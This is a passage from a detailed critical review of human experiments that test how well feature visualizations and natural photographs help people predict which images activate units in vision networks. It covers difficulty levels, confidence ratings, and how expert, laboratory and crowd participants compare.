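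Borowski and colleagues looked for what made the difficult cases hard. In some, the references were too diverse to suggest a common theme, or what they shared did not match any familiar concept. In others, the decisive detail was very small, such as an eye. References can also conflict. In one trial, the correct query was a frog, and the synthetic images on both sides contained eyes. The minimally activating images also had shapes like limbs, and the maximally activating ones had earthy colours, so a participant could see a resemblance to the frog on either side.

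The researchers' own impression of the images was a poor guide to the scores. For the unit whose stripes were clear only in the photographs, participants still gave eight correct answers with photographs and seven with synthetic images. For the unit in the frog trial, the counts were nine and eight. The researchers also say they were often surprised when participants found the right image and couldn't tell how participants had done it, so a high score can come from cues that nobody has identified.

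### Hand-picked and random units

Borowski and colleagues used the nine hand-picked units to test whether published feature visualizations look good because researchers select the best ones. All nine came from the pooling branch. Olah and colleagues had displayed most of them as particularly interpretable, but the published overview had no suitable unit for the last two modules, so Borowski and colleagues chose the units for those modules themselves.

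Participants did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant with photographs (p = .59) or with synthetic images (p = .18). The paper concludes that hand-picking matters little. Participants still did better with photographs than with synthetic images on the hand-picked units, so the main result doesn't depend on having tested feature visualization on units where it works unusually poorly.

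The non-significant results are weak evidence that there is no difference. The test used only ten participants' scores, each based on nine hand-picked trials per condition, so one mistake changes a score by 11 percentage points. With photographs, there was also little room to improve on 92 per cent. An analysis that combined both kinds of reference did find a significant effect of selection (F(1,9) = 6.14, p = .035). Borowski and colleagues report this in the appendix and say that the effect, if there is one, is small.

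That seems about right, but it answers only part of Kriegeskorte's question about how representative published images are. In the experiment, people predicted random units nearly as well as selected ones, but the random units' visualizations could be much less attractive or less meaningful. The stripe unit shows that a unit's score doesn't always match how its visualizations look.

### The scores as distances

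A gain of ten percentage points is harder to make near the top of the scale. Moving from 50 to 60 per cent correct takes only a little information, while moving from 82 to 92 per cent means eliminating more than half the remaining errors. Psychophysicists often convert proportions correct into *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how far apart two alternatives are for the observer, relative to the noise in the observer's impressions.

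For a two-alternative forced choice, the reasoning goes as follows. Each query image gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the references. The impression varies from trial to trial according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is d′ higher for the correct image than for the other. The participant picks the image with the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions then has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of a correct choice is

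P = Φ(d′ / √2), and therefore d′ = √2 · z(P),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z is its inverse. For 82 per cent, z is about 0.915, and multiplying by √2 gives about 1.3.

The d′ values in this table are arithmetic from the published percentages. They don't appear in the paper.

| References | Experiment I | d′ | Experiment II, same layout | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
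| None | close to 50% | close to 0 | not tested | – |
| Synthetic | 82 ± 4% | 1.3 | 72 ± 4% | 0.8 |
| Natural | 92 ± 2% | 2.0 | 91 ± 3% | 1.9 |

Measured in d′, the advantage of photographs is about 0.7 in Experiment I and 1.1 in Experiment II. A rise from 82 to 92 per cent correct is about twice as large in d′ as a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, which is less than 0.4. The published margins of error also apply to d′. A range of 78 to 86 per cent becomes a range of 1.1 to 1.5, so even the first decimal place is uncertain.

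The conversion assumes that both impressions are equally noisy and normally distributed, that participants don't favour the left or right image, and that they know what they are looking for. The last assumption is only roughly true here, because participants first have to work out from the references what counts as a match and may get it wrong.

The formula also treats all trials as equally difficult, which they clearly weren't. If participants scored 100 per cent on half the units and 64 per cent on the other half, the average would be 82 per cent and the formula would give a d′ of 1.3. But the second half would have a d′ of only about 0.5, and the first half would have no finite d′. The converted values are useful for comparing conditions tested on the same units, but they don't describe a typical unit.

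### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The query images and the natural references are both photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range. Synthetic references differ from the queries in colour, texture and composition, so participants have to match two different kinds of picture. Participants may have done better with photographs because these resemble the queries, without learning more about the unit from them.

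Borowski and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two replies. First, they argue that explanations of a network are mainly supposed to show how its units behave on natural inputs, so the test should use natural inputs. Second, they note that supporters of feature visualization consider it a strength that synthetic images don't have to look like photographs, because this supposedly lets the method capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, people who see synthetic images should predict the unit's response to photographs at least as well as people who see natural images, but they did worse.

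These replies are convincing as advice on which images to display in a tool for inspecting networks, since users who want to know which photographs will activate a unit are better off looking at other photographs. They are less convincing if the score is supposed to measure understanding. The correct query comes from the same end of the same ranking as the natural references, so it will often share incidental features with them, such as the sky behind birds, and a participant can often choose correctly by matching the sky. If the unit actually responds to feathers, a synthetic image that shows only feathers would explain it better but give the participant less to match.

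The synthetic references also activate the units about ten times as strongly as the natural ones. In the paper's plot of activations, the photographs at each end of the range lie too close together for their spread to be visible. Natural references therefore show participants almost exactly the level of activation they have to recognise in the query, while synthetic ones show a level far beyond it. If a unit responds to somewhat different things at the two levels, a synthetic image could accurately show what activates it at the extreme and still mislead people about photographs. Experiment I can't separate the effect of activation level from that of appearance, because the synthetic and natural references differ in both.

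In the patch experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, both query images come from the same photograph, so resemblance to the overall scene can't favour either. Participants scored about the same with synthetic references (68 ± 4%) as with photographs and other alternatives (66 to 67%), so photographs no longer had a lead. This would be expected if much of that lead came from matching whole scenes. But the patch task was also harder and left out the minimally activating references, and no kind of reference raised scores by more than about 8 points over having none. With benefits this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between photographs and synthetic images.

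## What happens when the query images are less extreme?

A forced choice is easiest when the two options differ as much as possible. When the queries come from opposite ends of a unit's range, their activations differ by almost as much as the photographs allow, and participants can recognise either query by its resemblance to the references from the same end.

Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that good scores on pairs of extreme query images may not carry over to photographs with intermediate activations. The design also does not establish whether the reference images show everything that activates the unit. In their introduction, they mention the criticism that maximally activating images may miss features that bring a unit to only, say, 70 per cent of its maximum. They plan to study query pairs with more similar activations.

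Images in the middle of the range may reveal little about a unit. For a control experiment, Colin and colleagues needed reference images that revealed almost nothing about a unit, and chose photographs ranked around 25,000 out of 50,000. Photographs between the middle and the extremes are more interesting because they activate the unit more than most do, and anyone who claims to know what the unit responds to should be able to recognise at least some of them.

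### The difficulty experiment

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, in addition to comparing nine models. They used two networks with the same architecture. ResNet-50 learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, while CLIP ResNet-50 first learned from 400 million images from the LAION collection. They kept the reference images at the extremes of each unit's range and made only the query images less extreme.

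The original task is the "easy" level. For the "medium", "hard" and "very hard" levels, the experimenters took the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. The paper gives only these upper percentiles, but the weakly activating query presumably moved to the 1st, 5th and 15th. If so, 98 per cent of photographs fall between the two queries in activation at the medium level, 90 per cent at the hard level and 70 per cent at the very hard level.

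With natural references, scores for both networks fell sharply from easy to medium, and further at the harder levels. The paper shows the scores in a bar chart without printing the values. As a rough starting point, Colin and colleagues quote 83 per cent for ResNet-50 in the original task. The project page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* says that interpretability "breaks down dramatically as the task is made harder".

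With synthetic references, scores fell close to chance. The chart shows this only for ResNet-50, and the paper is inconsistent about the difficulty level. The text and caption attribute the fall to the small step to medium, and according to the text, the experimenters did not test synthetic references at the hard level. But the chart labels the condition "hard". The queries therefore came from either the 99th percentile (medium) or the 95th (hard), which affects how surprising the result is.

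Readers should be able to calculate exact values from the individual responses, which the researchers published with the images participants saw as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Version 1.0 contains more than 120,000 responses, but the paper reports more than 130,000, so anyone recalculating the scores should first check that the dataset includes all the levels.

### How large is the first step?

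Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel describe the medium level as only slightly more difficult. The step spans many photographs even though it looks small in percentiles, because the training set has about 1.28 million of them. The easy queries come from roughly the first 200 places at each end of the list, while the 99th percentile is around place 12,800.

Scores would fall even for a unit that responds to one kind of content throughout its range, because less extreme queries differ less from each other. Suppose the activations follow a normal distribution. The 200th photograph from either end is then 3.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the two queries are about 7.2 standard deviations apart at the easy level, compared with about 4.7 at the medium level. If d′ shrinks in proportion to this gap, a score of 83 per cent at the easy level drops to about 73 per cent at the medium level, 67 at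 the hard level and 61 at the very hard level.

These percentages are not measurements, and a distribution with longer tails would make the first step steeper. But they show that a sharp early fall can happen even if people understand the unit, because they may be trying to recognise a weaker instance of what it responds to.

Even the very hard level is easier than comparing two photographs picked at random. Under the same assumption, its two query images are about 2.1 standard deviations apart, while two random photographs are 1.1 apart on average.

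### An oversight in the choice of units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports in its appendix that the same 80 units were meant to be tested at every level, but because of an oversight the levels shared only 63 of them. Part of the difference between two levels could therefore come from comparing different units.

They replotted the results for only the 63 shared units and found the same rapid decline. The mistake also probably had a limited effect. If 17 of the 80 units changed between two levels, and the replacements were 20 percentage points harder on average, the overall score would fall by only about four points. The analysis of the shared units is still the better one to cite because it compares each unit with itself.

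### Easy units don't reliably stay easy

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also looked at single units with natural references. For almost all of them, people did best at the easy level and worst at the hard level. But the size of the drop differed between units and was not strongly related to their scores at the easy level. A unit that people predicted almost perfectly at the easy level could become difficult at the medium level, while another unit's score fell much less.

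The easy score can still help predict the harder ones. If the drop is unrelated to the easy score, a unit that starts ten points ahead of another will, on average, still be ten points ahead after both have dropped. The units then partly keep their order, although a high easy score doesn't guarantee that a particular unit will do well on the harder tests.

Sampling error also makes the drops look more varied than they are. With thirty answers per unit at each level, a drop from 95 to 70 per cent has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Two units with the same true drop could easily differ by 13 points in the data. Some of the highest scores on the easy images will also be due to luck, and these tend to fall in a repeat measurement.

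A high score on extreme query images is therefore a reasonable basis for shortlisting units to study, but it is weak evidence that the reference images explain how a particular unit behaves on ordinary photographs. Checking that requires testing the unit with such photographs.

### Is the harder task fair?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel raise an objection to their own experiment. The distribution of a unit's activations might be *multimodal*, meaning that it has more than one peak, or *mode*. For example, it might have one large group and a small separate peak at the highest values. The photographs in the small peak might activate the unit for a different reason from the rest. References from the small peak would then not show participants the behaviour that the harder task tests with queries from the large group.

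The researchers reply that the activation distributions of 15 randomly chosen units each have a single peak with smoothly falling tails. The harder queries therefore belong to the same mode as the easy ones, and the researchers expect them to belong to a similar "behavioural regime".

One weakness of this reply is that the 15 units come from GoogLeNet, while the difficulty experiment used the two ResNets. The distributions may well be similar, but the plots don't show it.

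A more serious problem is inferring the content of the images from the shape of the distribution. A distribution of activations shows how many photographs reach each value, but not what they depict. If a unit responds to two kinds of content and their activations overlap enough, the two groups merge into a single peak. For example, two equally large groups with normal distributions and the same standard deviation produce only one peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A small group can lie much further out, in the tail of a large one, without forming a separate peak.

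Two peaks also don't prove that a unit responds to two kinds of content. A unit that responds only to text might have one peak for photographs with text and another for photographs without it. So counting peaks can't show whether the references and the harder queries activate the unit for the same reason.

### An invented unit

The following unit and its numbers are invented. It has activations for 1,280,000 photographs, of which 1,280, or one in a thousand, show a wicker basket. Activations for the basket photographs are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Activations for the other photographs are normally distributed with mean 0 and the same standard deviation, and they rise with the amount of foliage in the picture.

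About 200 basket photographs have activations above 5, and on average fewer than one other photograph does, so the nine maximally activating references will almost certainly all show baskets. The overall distribution still has only one peak, near zero, and falls smoothly from there, because the baskets are too few and their activations too spread out to form a second.

The table follows the two queries as they move inwards.

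| Level | Activations of the two queries | Gap | Photographs near the upper query that show a basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (about 200th from each end) | 5.0 and −3.6 | 8.6 | more than 99 in 100 |
| Medium (99th and 1st percentiles) | 2.4 and −2.3 | 4.7 | about 1 in 240 |
| Hard (95th and 5th percentiles) | 1.7 and −1.6 | 3.3 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| Very hard (85th and 15th percentiles) | 1.0 and −1.0 | 2.1 | about 1 in 47,000 |

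At the easy level, a participant who has concluded that the unit responds to baskets finds a basket in one query image and not in the other. At the medium level, the choice is probably between something like a leafy hedge and an empty beach. The participant is still right about the images that activate the unit most, but that doesn't help them choose. Some people might pick the hedge because its twigs look a little like wicker, and others would guess.

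The objection applies to this unit even though its distribution passes the unimodality test. It would take experiments to find out how many real units are like it. Polysemantic units are the obvious candidates, since their different kinds of content need not activate them equally strongly.

### What the fall in scores supports

Even if many units resembled the invented one, the experiment would support the conclusion that people who see only the extremes of a unit's range learn much less about its response to other photographs than their scores in the easy task suggest. This holds whether the harder queries show a fainter version of the same content or something else entirely, because in both cases the references did not prepare people for them.

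The results are weaker evidence that the units themselves are hard to understand. The invented unit can be described briefly and accurately as "baskets most of all, and otherwise foliage", and a participant who knew this could do well at every level. Participants would score low because the reference images show only baskets.

Later work suggests why scores fall. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that compares each query with the references using a computed measure of visual similarity. They checked its scores against the human data for the nine models. Two of the models had extra settings, most likely the difficulty levels, and counting these separately made 14 conditions. Across these conditions, the average computed and human scores had a correlation of 0.98. If the harder levels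 are among them, people probably do worse there largely because the queries look less like the references.

That still doesn't distinguish a fainter version of the same content from different content, since both make the queries look less like the references. A more direct test would take the references from the same percentiles as the queries. If people then did well at the medium level, the original references must have left out something that photographs can show. If they still did badly, the unit's moderate activations would probably have no pattern that people can pick up from examples. Researchers could also ask people to describe photographs sampled at regular steps along a unit's range, without telling them the activations, and see where the descriptions change.

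## What do confidence ratings, response times and impressions add?

A lucky guess and a sure recognition count equally toward the proportion correct, so Borowski and colleagues also recorded participants' confidence and response time on every trial. In separate trials, they asked how intuitive participants found the synthetic images.

Participants gave their choice and their confidence in a single click, so they were in effect using a six-step scale from certainty about one image to certainty about the other. The response time therefore covers both choosing an image and deciding how confident to be.

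Confidence ratings can show whether people know when they are right, which can distinguish two people with the same score. Suppose one recognises some answers and guesses the rest, while the other has a fairly good hunch every time. If both judge their own certainty well, the first will be right almost every time they rate their confidence 3 and half the time they rate it 1, while the second will mostly rate theirs 2. The first person is better placed to study a network, because they can rely on the answers they are sure of and check the others.

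### Confidence and speed in the first study

In Experiment I, participants who answered correctly said they were very confident much more often when the reference images were photographs than when they were synthetic (p < .001). Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Experiment II showed the same pattern.

Borowski and colleagues looked at correct answers separately, which keeps the larger number of errors with synthetic images from lowering the confidence ratings directly. But this doesn't fully separate confidence from accuracy, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If people either recognise the answer or guess, then at 82 per cent correct they recognise it in 64 per cent of trials and guess right in another 18 per cent, so 22 per cent of their correct answers are lucky guesses. At 92 per cent correct, only about 9 per cent are. Some of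 the difference in confidence would therefore appear even if people felt equally sure whenever they recognised the answer.

The p-value probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the test treats every rating as independent even though all of them came from ten people. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the same people rated both kinds of trial, so someone who rarely clicks 3 lowers the average for both.

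To find out whether people know when they are right, we have to compare their confidence on correct and incorrect answers. The paper's appendix plots confidence and response times for incorrect trials, but the text neither gives the values nor discusses them. The published scores also imply only about 36 errors with photographs and 81 with synthetic images, or roughly four and eight per person. Experiment I can show that photographs made people more confident, but it is too small to show reliably how well their confidence predicted their errors.

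At the end of the session, the researchers repeated the three trials in each condition that the participant had been most confident about and the three they had been least confident about. Participants mostly gave the same answers again with either kind of reference, but were only moderately consistent without references. Even their uncertain answers may have had a stable basis, or they may have remembered what they answered the first time. The paper doesn't report consistency separately for confident and unconfident answers.

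### What response times can show

Participants answered faster with photographs, perhaps because the right answer was easier to see, or because photographs take less time to look at than eighteen unfamiliar synthetic images. In conversations after the experiments, a few participants said that the synthetic images were exhausting to understand, which fits the second explanation. The proportion correct doesn't measure this effort, which matters to anyone who has to inspect hundreds of units.

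Four participants said that their first "gut feeling" about the synthetic images was more reliable. If they were right, quick answers should be correct more often than slow ones. But people also answer quickly when a trial is easy, so a link between speed and accuracy wouldn't show that thinking longer makes answers worse. A proper test would impose a short time limit on randomly chosen trials.

Zimmermann and colleagues took response times in their patch task as a sign that people decided carefully. The online participants took about 4 to 9 seconds per trial, with the longer times in the conditions with references. These times are reasonable evidence against random clicking but weak evidence of careful thought, because people with nine extra pictures on the screen will take longer even if they learn nothing from them. The researchers had also excluded anyone who finished the whole experiment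 in under 90 seconds (40 seconds without references), so the averages leave out the fastest clickers.

### Do people know when they are right?

The best evidence comes from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which compared nine models using the same three-point scale with many more people. For each model, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared how often answers were correct when participants gave a confidence of 1 and when they gave a 3. With natural exemplars, the confident answers were more often right for almost all models. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two of the seven models that had a synthetic condition. Participants could still tell that the synthetic images were harder overall, since they were more confident with natural exemplars for every model.

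The low scores with synthetic images don't explain this result. If people score 60 per cent because they recognise the answer in a fifth of trials and guess in the rest, their confident answers could still be right almost every time. Chance is also unlikely to have hidden a large difference. Each combination of model and condition has 63 participants with 40 main trials each, or 2,520 answers. If a fifth of these answers had a confidence of 1 and another fifth a confidence of 3, the difference in the proportion correct would have a standard error of about three percentage points. Repeated answers from the same people and about the same units would raise this somewhat, but a difference of 20 points would still be obvious.

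A likelier explanation is that synthetic images often seem to resemble query images in ways that have little to do with the unit's activation. A participant may be sure that a swirl of brown shapes matches the bird in one query image, while the unit responds to something else in the picture. People who use feature visualizations without a test therefore can't assume that the interpretations they feel sure about are correct. Participants in this study also received feedback after every trial, so they could learn when to distrust their judgment, whereas researchers looking through a network's units usually get no such feedback.

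When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the first study's comparison online, they also found signs of misplaced confidence. With synthetic images, their crowd workers seemed more confident than the laboratory participants and answered faster, but were right in only 65 per cent of trials. With photographs, the two groups were about equally fast.

However, the difference in confidence may come from how the two groups used the scale. Laboratory participants saw both kinds of reference, so they could reserve a rating of 3 for trials as clear as the best photographic ones. Each crowd worker saw only one kind, so someone who saw only synthetic images might click 3 for the clearest of those, while someone who had also seen photographs would have clicked 2. The laboratory participants also completed many more trials, and fatigue may have slowed them down.

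### How intuitive do the images seem?

Borowski and colleagues measured impressions more directly in *intuitiveness trials*. Participants saw a unit's maximally activating synthetic images alongside its maximally activating photographs. They used a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive) to rate how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs. These trials had no query images, so there was no correct answer.

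Everyone rated the same three units, one each from a low, middle and high layer. The researchers had picked them from a published selection of particularly interpretable units to give feature visualization its best chance of a high rating. The average ratings were still close to neutral, and individual ratings varied so widely that one person could find a unit's images intuitive while another found them of little use.

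In Experiment II, the 23 participants rated the three units before and after the main trials. Their ratings rose slightly on average, but the rise was significant only for the unit from the middle layer (p < .001), and it remains significant after correcting for testing three units. The cause of the rise is less clear. The main trials used other units, so participants hadn't practised on this one, but over a long session they may have learned to interpret synthetic images better, or just grown used to how such images look. A group that saw the images for the same length of time without doing the task would help to distinguish these explanations.

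The neutral ratings are compatible with the finding that synthetic images help people choose correctly, because an image can seem strange and still share enough colour or texture with the right query for people to identify it. The two results can't be compared unit by unit, because the researchers kept the three rated units out of the main trials. A direct comparison would require people to rate a unit's images and then predict its activations.

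Hase and Bansal made a similar comparison with text and tabular data. According to Borowski and colleagues' survey of earlier work, people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was varied widely and did not predict their performance. The survey also lists a study by Chu and colleagues (2020), in which people estimated ages from photographs of faces with a model's help. Faulty explanations did not reduce people's trust in the model. These studies concern a model's final output rather than single units, but they also found that people's impressions were a poor guide to an explanation's quality.

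### Confidence in written descriptions

Colin and colleagues collected confidence ratings in a task without a forced choice. Participants looked at images that characterise a feature, described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence in the description from 1 to 5. The features came from six vision transformers and were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to re-express a layer's activations as a few active directions out of many.

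The researchers wanted the ratings to distinguish two kinds of failure. If people disagree about a feature and have little confidence in their descriptions, the feature is probably ambiguous. If they are confident but their descriptions fit the images badly, they have probably misread it. The paper gives examples of both, and of features that people described well despite little confidence.

The table lists each model's average confidence and its rank on the study's three measures of interpretability, where 1 is the best rank. *Plausibility* is a computed measure of how well the descriptions fit the images, *agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions are, and *localizability* is how well other participants could point to where the feature responds in a new image.

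| Model | Average confidence | Plausibility rank | Agreement rank | Localizability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 3.68 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| ViT-B | 3.61 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CLIP | 3.51 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| ViT-S | 3.43 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DINOv3 | 3.41 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SigLIP | 3.38 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, received the highest confidence ratings but ranked last on two measures and second to last on the third. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. They note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

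The way the study scored descriptions probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because DINOv2 also did badly on the localizability task, which involved no descriptions. Scoring may still have contributed, since a computed score can undervalue a good description and two people can describe the same thing in different words. Confident participants might therefore sometimes have been right despite low scores.

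All six average confidence ratings lie within 0.3 points of each other on a five-point scale, and DINOv2 leads ViT-B by only 0.07. If we guess that the standard deviation is one point, then with about 750 ratings per model the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.05, before allowing for people's different habits with the scale. The data therefore don't firmly establish that DINOv2 draws more confidence than ViT-B, but they do support the conclusion that people were not noticeably less confident about DINOv2's features, although they understood them less well.

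Colin and colleagues also report that confidence correlates weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). These figures probably describe individual features or answers, because the six models' published scores give different rank correlations, about 0.26 for plausibility and −0.20 for agreement. Excluding one model, DINOv2, raises these to 0.7 and 0.4, but five models are too few to establish a correlation.

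Impressions are good evidence of what a set of images is like to use, including how tiring it is, but not of whether people have understood a unit. Confidence ratings can help to sort answers to the forced-choice task when the reference images are photographs, because researchers have found that more confident answers tend to be more accurate. They mostly did not find this relationship for synthetic images. Researchers would need to test for it with any new kind of explanation before relying on confidence ratings.

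### What would a calibration analysis need?

People are *calibrated* if their stated certainty matches how often they are right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers they give with 80 per cent certainty are correct. None of these studies can test calibration, because a rating such as "somewhat confident" doesn't correspond to a percentage. They can show only whether people are right more often when they are more confident.

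Even that is hard to establish from pooled answers, because a cautious person and an uncertain one may both click 1. Suppose one participant is right in 90 per cent of trials and always clicks 3, while another is right in 60 per cent and always clicks 1. In the pooled data, confident answers are right more often than unconfident ones, although neither participant's ratings distinguish their correct answers from their errors. If the two swapped ratings, confident answers would be right less often. Differences between people could therefore have strengthened or weakened the link between confidence and accuracy in the nine-model comparison.

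The remedy is to compare each person's answers with one another. For example, one can pair each participant's correct answers with their incorrect ones and calculate how often the correct answer has the higher rating, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 means that the ratings don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly. A scale with only three steps produces many ties, which pull the result towards 0.5 for people who nearly always click the same number. A scale from 50 to 100 per cent certain would reduce this problem and also let researchers test calibration. Participants would need a reason to use it carefully, such as a bonus that depends on both their accuracy and their stated certainty. The crowd workers in the nine-model comparison received the same pay whatever they clicked.

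Each person must also make enough errors. A participant who scores 83 per cent on 40 main trials makes about seven, too few for a reliable individual result. An analysis would have to combine many people while allowing each to use the confidence scale differently. It should also allow for differences between units, since people may know which units are hard without knowing which of their answers about a given unit are wrong. The dataset released with *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* is a good place to start because it records the choice, confidence rating and response time for every answer. If the answers can be grouped by participant, researchers could test whether the weak link between confidence and accuracy for synthetic images holds within individuals.

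## Do experts do better than lay participants, and can crowd workers replace the laboratory?

Borowski and colleagues held that explanations should be useful to anyone affected by an algorithm's decision, not just to specialists. In Experiment II they therefore tested 13 lay participants alongside ten experts. They expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference between the groups (p = .44). Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. The researchers concluded that the task doesn't require much experience with convolutional networks, and that later studies might recruit from larger pools of lay people. Most of the data on this task now come from crowd workers.

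As far as the researchers knew, nobody had compared the two groups on an explanation method before. Earlier studies had tested only experts or only lay people. An expert in Experiment II was someone who knew convolutional networks or had worked with them, and most also knew feature visualization. (A table caption in the appendix counts "13 naive and 10 lay participants", which must be a slip for 13 lay participants and ten experts.)

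Borowski and colleagues also grouped the experts by whether they were unfamiliar with feature visualization, had read or heard about it, or had used it. With synthetic images, scores fell with experience in Experiment I but rose in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups had only one member, so the opposite trends are probably noise. Computational neuroscientists scored about the same as experts in computer vision and machine learning. The researchers had thought the neuroscientists might have an advantage, because many of them work with images optimised to excite cells in monkeys or rodents.

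### How large a difference could the study have missed?

With groups this small, a non-significant result still leaves room for a difference that matters.

The published test gives F(1,21) = 0.6. With two groups, the square root of F is the difference between their averages in standard errors, here about 0.77. If s is the standard deviation of individual participants' overall scores, the standard error of the difference is

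s · √(1/10 + 1/13) ≈ 0.42 s.

The paper doesn't report s, but we can estimate it. Each person answered 160 main trials, and at an average score of around 75 per cent, chance alone would produce an s of about 3.4 percentage points. Differences in skill would add to this, so 5 points is a reasonable guess. With that value, the standard error is 2.1 points and the observed difference is about 1.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a lead of about 6 points for the group that scored higher to a lead of about 3 points for the other group.

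With the same guess, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 points, but just over a 25 per cent chance of detecting one of 3 points. Experts could therefore be slightly better at the task without the study detecting it. They are unlikely to be 10 points better, the difference that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later chose as practically relevant when comparing models. Changing the reference images matters more than expertise, since participants scored 9 to 19 points higher with photographs than with synthetic images in the two layouts with published scores.

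Experts might still have a particular advantage with synthetic images, which look strange to people who haven't seen them before, but the test for this was also non-significant (F(1,21) = 0.4, p = .53). If photographs led synthetic images by an average of 14 points across the four layouts, the published statistics imply that this lead differed by about 1 point between experts and lay people, with a confidence interval reaching about 5 points. The data are therefore consistent with expertise helping modestly with synthetic images, but not with only experts being able to use them.

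These calculations apply to the people in the study and others like them. The 23 participants averaged 28 years old, and the 13 lay people, who came to a university laboratory, are a narrow sample of everyone affected by an algorithm's decisions.

### Why knowing about networks might not help

The task gives experts little opportunity to use what they know, because the pictures contain everything needed for the answer and everyone has practised comparing pictures. An expert knows what early and late layers tend to respond to, but nobody told participants which layer a unit came from. Borowski and colleagues suggest giving future participants this information. That would test expertise better, because a lay person could not use the name of a layer.

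Feedback may also have helped lay participants catch up with experts. Most participants said they had changed their strategy during the experiment, and lay participants especially stressed that seeing the correct answer after each trial had helped them learn new strategies. With photographs, experts also had little room to do better, at least in the fullest layout, where the average was already 91 per cent.

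The lack of a clear difference between experts and lay participants is therefore weak evidence of how well lay people could do the rest of an interpretability researcher's work. Researchers also have to decide which units to look at, form hypotheses about how units combine, and think of images that would prove those hypotheses wrong. Experience probably helps with these steps, which the experiment didn't include.

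### From the laboratory to Mechanical Turk

The laboratory experiments took place in a darkened chamber. Participants rested their chins on a support that kept their eyes 60 centimetres from the screen, so each picture appeared the same size to everyone. Before the session, the first author explained the task to each person and made sure they understood it. Experts received €15 an hour and lay participants €10.

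Crowd workers do the task at home on their own screens, with written instructions and no experimenter to answer questions, but researchers can recruit hundreds or thousands of them. Losing control over viewing conditions probably matters less here than in, for example, experiments that measure the faintest contrast people can see, because most of the useful cues are easy to see. A small screen could still make the task harder when the deciding detail is an eye in one of twenty pictures.

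Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the original laboratory result would hold with crowd workers. They repeated the comparison of photographs and synthetic images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online jobs, using nine of the original 45 units. They recruited 260 people, 130 for each kind of reference, which they calculated would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original one. Each worker read one example, did two practice trials and then answered nine main trials and three catch trials. The task took less than four minutes on average.

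The crowd workers scored 84 ± 3% with photographs and 65 ± 3% with synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues take the result as a sign that the environment does not influence the outcome. This holds for the direction of the effect but not for its size, since the 19-point gap was 2.1 times the gap in the laboratory data. The crowd workers also scored 8 points lower than the laboratory participants with photographs and 17 points lower with synthetic images, although this comparison is rough because the laboratory scores of 92% and 82% cover all 45 units.

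Careless workers can't account for this pattern unless there were many more of them in the synthetic condition. Suppose some workers guessed on every trial and the rest performed like the laboratory participants. About 19 per cent would have to be guessing to lower accuracy from 92 per cent to 84. The same share would lower 82 per cent only to 76, not to 65.

A more plausible cause is that crowd workers had less practice. Laboratory participants in Experiment I did 45 main trials with each kind of reference, which gave them time to learn which resemblances to trust, while each crowd worker did only nine. If people take longer to learn to interpret unfamiliar images, a short session would lower scores most for synthetic references. Differences between the units may also have contributed.

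Researchers can therefore use crowd workers to find out which of two kinds of reference helps people more. They shouldn't compare crowd scores with laboratory scores as if only the images or the models had changed.

Zimmermann and colleagues also compared crowd workers with experts in their harder task, which used partly covered photographs. The experts, the study's two first authors, did only 1 to 6 per cent better than the crowd. The researchers therefore argue that the crowd scored low, between 60 and 68 per cent, because the task was hard, not because the workers weren't trying. This argument is reasonable, since the two experts designed the experiment and certainly understood it and tried hard.

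The comparison is a weak measure of what expertise adds. It involves only two people, who worked through all five conditions and so had seen the same query images several times. A lead of up to 6 per cent is also not small in this task, where the reference images raised the crowd's scores by only 6 to 8 percentage points.

### Keeping inattentive people out

Borowski and colleagues excluded nobody from their laboratory experiments, although nine of the 23 people in Experiment II missed one or two catch trials out of 32. Online studies have no experimenter present, so researchers set rules in advance and discard the data of anyone who breaks them.

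*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* has the strictest recruitment criteria. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel admitted only workers in the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. They wanted people with adequate English, and thought it unethical to pay unreasonably more than other work in the worker's country. Workers also needed at least 2,000 approved jobs on the platform and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. In the instructions, the researchers asked which set of reference images fits the query better, and deliberately gave no hints such as looking at colours or shapes. Workers learned the task from at least five hand-picked practice trials.

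The table compares the rules that the studies applied once people had started.

| Study | Practice | Catch trials | Time | Position of answers | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
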